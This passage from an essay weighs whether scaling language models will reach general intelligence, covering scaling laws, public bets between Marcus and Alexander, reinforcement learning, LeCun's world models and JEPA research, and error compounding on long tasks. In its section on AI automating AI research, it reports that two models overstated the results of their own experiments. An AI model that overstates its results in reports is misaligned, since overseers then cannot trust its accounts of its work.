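Supporters of scaling also have a measurement on their side. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and computation, in charts that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. A common form of the law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
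- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many smaller models.

DeepMind researchers fitted this equation in 2022 and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Others have since revised these constants, but the original values are good enough for an illustration. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the equation's second term is 406.4 ÷ (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.0835 and its third is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.1632. Adding both to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937. The same calculation can predict the loss of models that nobody has built.

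| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.853 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 |

Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes about 100 times the computation and halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124. Data matters as much as size here, since a model with unlimited parameters but only the original data would do worse than the 700-billion-parameter model with ten times the data.

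These predictions can be very accurate. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, cites OpenAI's report that it forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The sceptic answers that nobody cares about predicting the next token, which models already do better than people.

The sceptic has a point, because predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its abilities. When the loss falls from 1.937 to 1.814, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Nobody could tell from this what new abilities the model will have. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model that used to give the right answer a probability of 0.1 now gives it 0.9. The model has gone from failing at arithmetic to being fairly good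 at it, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002.

Long tasks make the link even harder to see. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 8% of attempts. At 99% per step it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 95%. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to do the whole task.

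The claim that lower loss brings broader ability therefore depends on experience, not on the equation. Experience so far supports it, since larger models do better on almost every test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the varied techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. On OpenAI's own test set, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, but OpenAI learned what a model at that loss could do by building one.

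### What "scaling" has come to include

In 2022, the scaling debate was mostly about training bigger models to predict more text. Scaling now also includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before the model answers.

Patel's believer explained in 2023 why the new methods might work. If a model can already solve a hard problem once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning can reward the successful attempt, and the success rate may rise to 10 in 100 and then 90. The developers can then move on to harder problems. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would give them almost nothing to reward, so reinforcement learning only became practical for hard problems once pretraining had produced good enough models. Patel's sceptic replied that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities rather than bring out ones it already had. That doubt was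 reasonable in 2023, but it matters much less after the mathematical results of 2026, because the ability to settle famous open problems would be remarkable even if reinforcement learning had only brought it out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. It was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

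With this change, the companies partly conceded the critics' point. Marcus and others had said that more text would not be enough, and the companies did add something else. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the best-known defenders of scaling, now lists both training chatbots on human feedback and having them reason before answering among the landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs.

But Marcus specifically proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are general methods that turn computation into ability with little hand-built knowledge. Both fit the bitter lesson well, because Sutton's essay named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Sutton criticized LLMs, however, in a 2025 interview with Patel, objecting that they learn by imitating people's text and not from the consequences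 of their own actions.

The wider meaning makes the claim harder to refute, because scaling can't fail if every successful technique counts as scaling once companies have spent enough money on it. Alexander avoided this problem in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (June 2022) by giving probabilities. He gave a 90% chance that the first AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would also do so without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic systems Marcus favours. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further big new idea, so even a leading defender of scaling thought AGI would more likely than not need one.

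### Do bigger models stop making silly mistakes?

The argument between Alexander and Marcus began with simple mistakes made by language models. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, it answered that two trophies on a table plus another made five. In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had patched the published examples. He reported in *My Bet* that the model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also gave the newer model four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

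Marcus replied that the new models had merely been trained on more word sequences and still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose, but he disputed that failures in small models show much about large ones. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. The human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, by an estimate that Alexander himself called irresponsible. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, though nobody thinks five-year-olds lack an essential part of a mind.

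This is a good reply to anyone who thinks GPT-3's failures ruled out scaling, though Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never said they did. The reply is weaker as an argument that scaling will succeed. Alexander asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later model shouldn't reach 100%. One might, but many things improve quickly and then level off.

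Alexander did take a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators would need a real model of the world to follow complicated instructions. They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got three of the five completely right, given ten tries at each. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history.

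| Date | Best model tried | Prompts fully right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander's own marking) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander announced victory in September 2022, but professional raters judged that Imagen had succeeded on only one of five prompts. He was right that image models would improve, but much too optimistic about how quickly.

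Under the bet's generous rules, a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have had a 65% chance of passing any one prompt and a 77% chance of winning. But GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a row of five characters including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. It also failed on Alexander's own harder prompt, about a fox with a newspaper and a raven. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which is a year away.

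Particular mistakes have kept disappearing, as Alexander expected, and new ones have kept turning up, as Marcus expected. More importantly, the new mistakes come on harder tasks. GPT-2 couldn't add one trophy to two, whereas GPT-4o left out one of a bear's three heads in a picture with five strange characters. If the same missing ability explained both failures, it is hard to see why newer models would get the easy cases right first.

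### Four more predictions from 2022

**Marcus's tasks.** In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
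- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose the bet if AI managed three of the five tasks. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three. The offer grew to $500,000 as others joined, but Musk had not answered a week after the letter.

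AI is closest to success on mathematical proofs. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that the disproof had passed the proof checker Lean. Novels also look within reach, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025. Films are less certain, because GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for vision on the same test. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but even human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines that are "bug-free". No robot can cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen.

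Marcus will probably lose the bet on this list, with three years still to go. A July 2025 copy of a Metaculus forecasting page already shows a 97% chance that AI would complete more than two of his tasks before 2030. But the bet was about AI in general, not scaling. Marcus wrote in the same letter that AGI by the end of the decade would require investment in other ideas, so a loss would refute his forecast without showing that scaling was the reason AI completed the tasks.

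In July 2022 Pinker wrote that AI better than human drivers "appears to be years if not decades away". Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as those of the taxi company Waymo, already seemed nearly as safe as people. Just over four years later, in November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

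The same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Marcus had warned Musk about this kind of rare event, for which there is little training data. Waymo's record shows that a system can be much safer than people on average and still do things that almost no human driver would. It is also poor evidence that scaling alone is enough, because much of Waymo's engineering is specific to driving.

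In his first essay on Aaronson's blog, Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He blamed its design, which he said was good at extending text but could not represent what a person intends to say. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and more than a billion people now use AI. In December 2026 OpenAI gave subscribers paying $20 a month access to its personal agents, which can send email and make purchases for them. Pinker was describing the present more than making a prediction, but the design he blamed did not prevent these uses, because further training was enough to make text predictors follow instructions.

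**Aaronson on proofs.** Aaronson made no firm forecast, but he wrote that by the end of the decade people would know much more about whether larger language models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. The answer for proofs came four years early. Besides the unit distance and Riemann results, OpenAI's models proved in autumn 2026 that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

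### The objection from children

Pinker also pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. The comparison is strong evidence for his claim that human language doesn't work like GPT-3.

It is weaker as an argument that scaling can't produce AGI, since a machine that learns inefficiently may still end up more capable. Children also have advantages that a word count leaves out. Pinker noted that they see, touch and talk to people, and Patel's believer adds that their genes carry the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

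Wasteful learning becomes a serious obstacle when the data run out. Patel's sceptic estimated that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than was available, and expected high-quality text to run short in 2024. This was worrying because, as the loss table shows, extra parameters can't make up for missing data beyond a certain point. In mathematics and programming, developers got round the shortage by having models generate their own practice material, which a computer then marked.

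That solution works badly where nobody can mark the answers automatically. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from late 2025, gives the example of psychotherapy. Privacy rules mean that hardly any recordings of sessions exist, and even professors struggle to find material for their students. Private business negotiations pose the same problem. If AI must learn each such skill from thousands of examples, scaling won't supply them. Scaling will succeed only if AI can apply skills learned from plentiful data to areas where data is scarce.

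### Having skills and learning them

The same essay argues that a large stock of skills is not general intelligence, which means learning quickly. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. A human who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for a total of 23 years, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. Some leading players also suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its opponents learned its weaknesses, while AlphaStar had stopped learning.

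This was a fair criticism of AlphaStar, but LLMs can learn from what they have just read or tried, even though their parameters stay fixed after training. That is how GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games so efficiently. However, such learning lasts only as long as the model keeps its notes, whereas a person who masters a game is still better at it days later without having to reread anything.

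The essay also argued that LLMs had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that another millionfold increase in scale probably would not change this. About six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The essay had treated the lack of new ideas as evidence of a basic defect in how LLMs generalise, so the failure of its prediction weakens its whole case, including its estimate of less than a 0.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2032.

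Its objection about resources has held up better. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that if companies increased reinforcement learning by the same factor again, they would need a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Companies plainly can't do that, but they can scale other things and find ways to get more from the same computation.

### Can AI find the next method itself?

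Some supporters of scaling expect AI to make up for whatever is missing by doing the research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already seen the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

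One task can't show how well AI does research in general. But Fable 5 made almost no progress on a problem that human AI researchers had recently solved, even though Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis within weeks of this test. A mathematician can check each step of a proof, whereas an AI researcher has to decide which expensive experiments to run and then interpret noisy results honestly. Much of the work people do is more like AI research than mathematics in this respect.

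OpenAI's pretraining loss, however, has recently been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models with a colleague at the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

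These figures count strongly against the view, common in 2025, that gains from pretraining had plateaued. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory. The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, so the figures may reflect progress in programming more than in other subjects. Longer reasoning can't explain them, because they measure only how well the base model predicts text.

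The acceleration gives less support to the simplest version of the scaling argument, though. Under the equation above, a company that started at Chinchilla's size and used ten times more computation each year would see its loss fall by 0.072 in the first year and 0.051 in the second, so steady growth in computation should produce smaller and smaller gains. A sevenfold acceleration therefore suggests either an extraordinary jump in computation or better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. Pachocki writes of a possible avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If new methods are responsible, people and machines are still finding important ideas, and scaling up the old methods alone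 would not have worked as well.

### If AGI needs a new idea, how long is the wait?

Many sceptics conclude that because LLMs can't become AGI, AGI must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) argues that this doesn't follow even if they are right about LLMs. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning but not LLMs, so on his view the field needs an advance about as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. That might take an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

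Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. One way to make this exact is to assume we are equally likely to be at any point in the present era. Then, if the era has lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends within another *r* years is *r*/(*t* + *r*).

| Size of advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
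|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (9 years old) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (16 years old) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander quotes the first two columns and concludes that the sceptics should take AGI within three to five years seriously. His arithmetic is right, and a 25% chance is far too large to ignore. But the third column, from the same formula, gives a 25% chance that the smaller advance won't arrive until after 2053, and the same chance that the larger one won't arrive until after 2074.

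The answer also depends heavily on which discoveries count. Alexander's list jumps from networks with several layers in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied Lindy's Law in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985, 25 years too early. If the list included the training method that became standard in the 1980s, the forecast would look excellent. If the next advance needs to be only as big as reasoning before answering, which dates from 2024, the rule gives a 25% chance that it will come within eight months. Lindy's Law is useful for little more than showing that nobody should be confident of a long wait.

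Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI is beginning to help them. He also expects companies to exploit a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. These are good reasons to expect faster progress, although a new design might need different data or different chips.

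Alexander's last argument is that companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have, and then scaling will resume. This assumes that one of those proposals is good enough. One may be, since companies have little reason to publicise ideas they don't yet need. But by the same reasoning, the success of LLMs draws money and talent away from the alternatives, so they could be less developed than he expects if progress stalls. Even then, sceptics would need a reason to think the missing idea is unusually hard to find, and the limits of LLMs alone don't show that it is.

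## The argument that pursuing goals needs a world model and common sense

Marcus and LeCun disagree about what should replace or supplement today's LLMs, but both think these models lack the ability to work out what their actions will do. Both also think an agent needs this ability to pursue goals reliably in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose a robot that already chops, boils and fries well has to cook fish and rice in a kitchen it has never seen. Only one ring on the hob works, so it has to decide what to cook first. The rice will stay hot under a lid and the fish will go cold, so the rice should go first. Then the robot can't find a lid, and has to realise that a plate would do. It must foresee the effect of each action, choose an order and change the plan when something goes wrong, and getting better at chopping won't help it do these things.

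An agent can instead learn what to do without predicting anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on its task and its history of observations and actions. Experienced cooks do much of their work this way, out of habit.

Habit works poorly when situations vary in many ways at once. If kitchens differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the hob is gas or the oven has a fan, someone who learned a separate response to every possible kitchen would need about a million lessons. If the features have separate effects, someone can learn those effects in only 20 lessons. Prediction also matters when a mistake is hard to undo. A cook who learns only by trial and error has to throw water on burning oil to find out that it spreads the fire.

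This argument for foresight is strong in situations that are both new and risky, but weaker elsewhere. A policy can generalise too, because neural networks don't store a separate response for every kitchen. And a cook who can taste the soup and add salt doesn't need to predict accurately how salty it will be.

### From Craik to LeCun

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of their own possible actions, which lets them try out alternatives before acting. AI researchers usually trace the idea of a world model to him, according to Huxiu's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026). Craik compared such a model to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea but behaved like it in the ways that mattered. Engineers later used equations in much the same way to plan the movements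 of machines whose behaviour they understood.

Marcus and Ernest Davis used the idea to criticize language models. In 2020 they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. They argue that huge training sets only compensate for a missing world model, because with enough text the training data includes something close to most questions, and the network rarely has to work out what would happen.

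That would explain why the silly mistakes Marcus collected occurred in increasingly strange cases as models grew. But the same thing would happen if the extra data had taught the networks a better model of the world, so counting mistakes can't show which explanation is right.

LeCun wants a network to learn its world model from video and other sensor data, whereas Marcus favours explicit symbols. LeCun (2022) set out a complete design in a position paper, which he described as a vision and not a scholarly paper in the usual sense. It has six modules:

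- Perception estimates the current state of the world, such as how hot the oil is.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a series of imagined actions.
- The cost module gives each state a single number for "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low.
- Short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs.
- The actor proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest predicted cost.
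- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The actor carries out the first action of its best plan, observes the result and plans again. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would raise or lower the cost.

For example, suppose the world model predicts that oil will reach 20 + 40*d* degrees when the dial is at *d*. The agent's goal is 180 degrees, so its cost is (predicted temperature − 180)². At *d* = 3, the predicted temperature is 140 degrees and the cost is 1,600. Turning the dial up lowers the cost until it reaches zero at *d* = 4. The agent can find the right setting without heating any oil.

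An LLM picks one token after another, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun objects that a pure LLM does not search among possible answers. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose the best, but he doesn't count those as pure LLMs, which makes his objection much narrower. Leading developers now train their models to reason at length before answering, and their agents can try something, see the result and try again.

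Temple University slides on LeCun's paper describe common sense as a collection of models an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. His design has no separate module for it. A cook with common sense knows that a plastic bowl will melt on the hob, even if no recipe mentions it. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun also speculates that human common sense comes from having a single world model for all tasks. That idea fits awkwardly with the SAI paper he co-wrote four years later, which argues that AI must specialise, because a world model that served every task would be very general.

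### Predicting a summary of the scene

To learn the world model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. When it learns from recordings of a robot, training works roughly like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns the current camera image into a much shorter list of numbers, its representation of the scene.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this list and the robot's next action and predicts the list for the next moment.
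3. The encoder turns the image that actually came next into a list too.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the predicted list closer to the actual one.

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while its representation may contain only a few hundred.

LeCun thinks predicting every pixel is a mistake. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is fixed, but nobody can do the same for every possible video frame. Many details are also unpredictable. If a pixel in a cloud of steam is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a model that minimises its average squared error will predict 0.5, a grey that never occurs. A JEPA can ignore the exact shape of the steam and keep the fact that the water is boiling.

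A JEPA could make perfect predictions by representing every scene with the same list of numbers, but they would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish one scene from another. Researchers call this collapse, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes a family of methods that prevent it by training the representations to retain as much information as possible.

Planning without generating images also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates images needs about four minutes. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for tasks that require quick reactions, such as catching a falling object.

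Discarding whatever is hard to predict is risky. A toddler running around a kitchen is very hard to predict, but is also what a robot most needs to watch. LeCun's answer is to use several levels, with the lower ones tracking fast-moving details and the higher ones making longer plans.

### Four things called world models

In 2026, LeCun said on a podcast that "world model" was quickly becoming a buzzword (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). People use the term to mean at least four different things.

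| What people call a world model | What it could offer the robot cook | What it lacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of the current state | The knowledge that the oil is hot and the lid is missing | What will happen next |
| A predictor of the effects of actions | A warning that wet fish will make the oil spit | A reason to prefer one result to another |
| A simulator | A virtual kitchen to practise in | A way to choose actions |
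| A video generator | A realistic film of someone frying fish | Any guarantee that the physics is right |

Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, draws a similar distinction between renderers, simulators and planners. According to Fortune (2026), she warns that renderers, which are designed to look good, can't be relied on to teach robots much. The newsletter *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage* reports that World Labs' Atlas model generates up to a minute of high-resolution video and reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions from a few photos. These abilities are useful to a film studio, but they don't show that Atlas can predict what happens when a robot pulls a tablecloth.

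LeCun's claim is about the predictor, so evidence for one of the other three may have little bearing on it. For instance, a language model might represent the position of every piece on a chessboard and still be bad at predicting how a move will change the game.

The claim is also hard to test because the term "world model" is vague. Melanie Mitchell told Huxiu's source that the term has come to mean whatever current AI systems lack, which would rule out LLMs by definition. Zhu points out that some people instead treat every action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, which would mean that every competent agent has one. Experiments can test the claim only under a definition between these extremes, such as LeCun's.

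### What AMI Labs has said and shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs wants to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions, and it plans to apply them in factories, robotics and healthcare.

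Yann LeCun said in an April lecture that current AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Five months later, GPT-6 Astra predicted the effects of its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the second claim now looks too strong. The first may hold up better, since those games are far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

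AMI Labs had released no product, hosted model or developer service by late November, according to FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026). In January its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected something usable in about a year. By April, reports suggested that a product to sell might take "maybe five years", and in October LeCun said the first product was coming "soon". A research company can reasonably go a year without a product, but it is hard to tell from these dates how close AMI Labs is to having one.

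LeBrun also said in July that world models complement LLMs rather than replace them, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026). This is a much more modest position than calling LLMs a dead end. FutureSearch gives AMI Labs a 21% chance of beating frontier LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028, though its forecaster admits to believing in LLMs.

The company's most informative public result is *H-JEPA*, a paper from October by Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026). They stacked several JEPAs, with each level predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the lower levels plan how to reach each point along it.

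In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. It succeeded in 18% of attempts when it planned at one level and 73% when it planned at three, and the three-level version used less computation to plan. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, which isn't needed to choose a corridor. A rival system with three levels that all used the same representation did only a little more than half as well, so the improvement came partly from the abstraction and not only from the longer steps.

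More levels didn't always help. A fourth level cut success in the maze to 63%. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, three levels did badly, probably because many of the recordings were too short to train them. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of real robots, but they didn't use it to control one. They also didn't compare it with an LLM. The results are good evidence that a hierarchy improves a JEPA, but they don't show that a JEPA is a better route to AGI.

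Researchers at Meta have continued to develop JEPAs without LeCun. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, then used them to control real robot arms. Prediction error fell along a regular curve as computation increased, and larger models were better at grasping, lifting and placing objects. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

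JEPAs benefit from scaling much as LLMs do. Even if LeCun is right that AGI needs a new design, the supporters of scaling could still be right that it will take an enormous amount of computation.

### Do small errors doom long tasks?

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that LLMs are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors compound. If each step is right with probability 1 − *e* and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.001, an agent will complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. He thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

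The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent. An agent that attempts 1,000 tasks of 1,000 steps each, and averages one error per 1,000 steps, will make about 1,000 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 63% of the tasks will contain at least one. If they come in clusters of 20, because the agent has completely misunderstood some tasks, they will spoil only 50 tasks, or 5%.

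The formula also assumes that a mistake is permanent. If an agent notices and repairs 99% of its errors, *e* effectively falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Programmers correct their errors this way when they run a program, see that it has crashed and fix it. This works less well when the agent gets no clear sign that it has gone wrong, as in AI research, where Epoch AI found that models overstated the results of their own experiments.

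Some evidence suggests that success falls with task length roughly as the formula predicts. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model could complete about half of software tasks that took skilled people an hour, and about 80% of those that took 15 minutes. The second figure is close to the 84% expected of an agent that fails at a constant rate and completes half of the hour-long tasks.

However, the error rate can fall. At the rate METR found in 2025, an agent would complete a 25-hour project about once in 34 million attempts. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index represent more than 25 hours of professional work on average, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them in 2026. The comparison is loose, because many of the projects are shorter than average and the work differs from METR's tasks, but agents now complete tasks they would almost never have completed at the old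 rate. They still fail at most of these projects, so reliability over long tasks remains a weakness.

Compounding error is a problem for world models too. A model that predicts the distant future in many small steps feeds each mistake into the next prediction, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason for building H-JEPA. One step at H-JEPA's third level covers four ordinary steps, so that level needs 250 predictions to look 1,000 ordinary steps ahead. If each prediction were right with probability 0.999, all 250 would be right 78% of the time, compared with 37% for 1,000 predictions. Zholus and colleagues address the problem by training their model on its own predictions, so that it learns to predict despite earlier mistakes.

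LLM developers can use similar remedies. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and an agent can write an outline before filling in the details. Compounding error is a good reason to give agents feedback and plans at several levels of detail, but it isn't a reason to choose a JEPA over an LLM.

### What a child sees

LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what children learn from their senses. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that an LLM trains on text that would take a person half a million years to read, while a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours.

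In his lectures, LeCun compares an LLM's training text with a child's visual input by converting both into bytes. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each receives roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total. If each fibre carries one byte per second, a child receives about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 hours. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in slightly more data by eye than an LLM gets from nearly all the text on the public internet. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's conclusion that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

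Pinker made almost the opposite complaint about GPT-3, that children need far less data than a language model. They can both be right, because Pinker was counting words and LeCun is counting bytes.

But a byte of vision usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about seven billion bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system can learn by prediction only if some parts of its data help it predict others. That explains why a system can learn from video, but it doesn't show that 10¹⁴ bytes of video contain as much knowledge as 10¹⁴ bytes of text.

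Children born blind are a more serious problem for the calculation. They develop common sense about objects and people without any of this visual data, so common sense doesn't depend on a hundred trillion bytes from the eyes. Their example doesn't show that language is enough, because they can still touch things, hear them and move around.

Text also contains what other people have learned from their senses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told IBM that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. He was criticising deep learning systems, which in his view had done nothing similar. But his example also supports learning from text, since a system that can read doesn't have to repeat that process. Text helps least with things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg, and LeCun's argument is strongest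 there. Developers already add pictures, sound and video to LLMs' training, although GPT-5 was still weak at vision.

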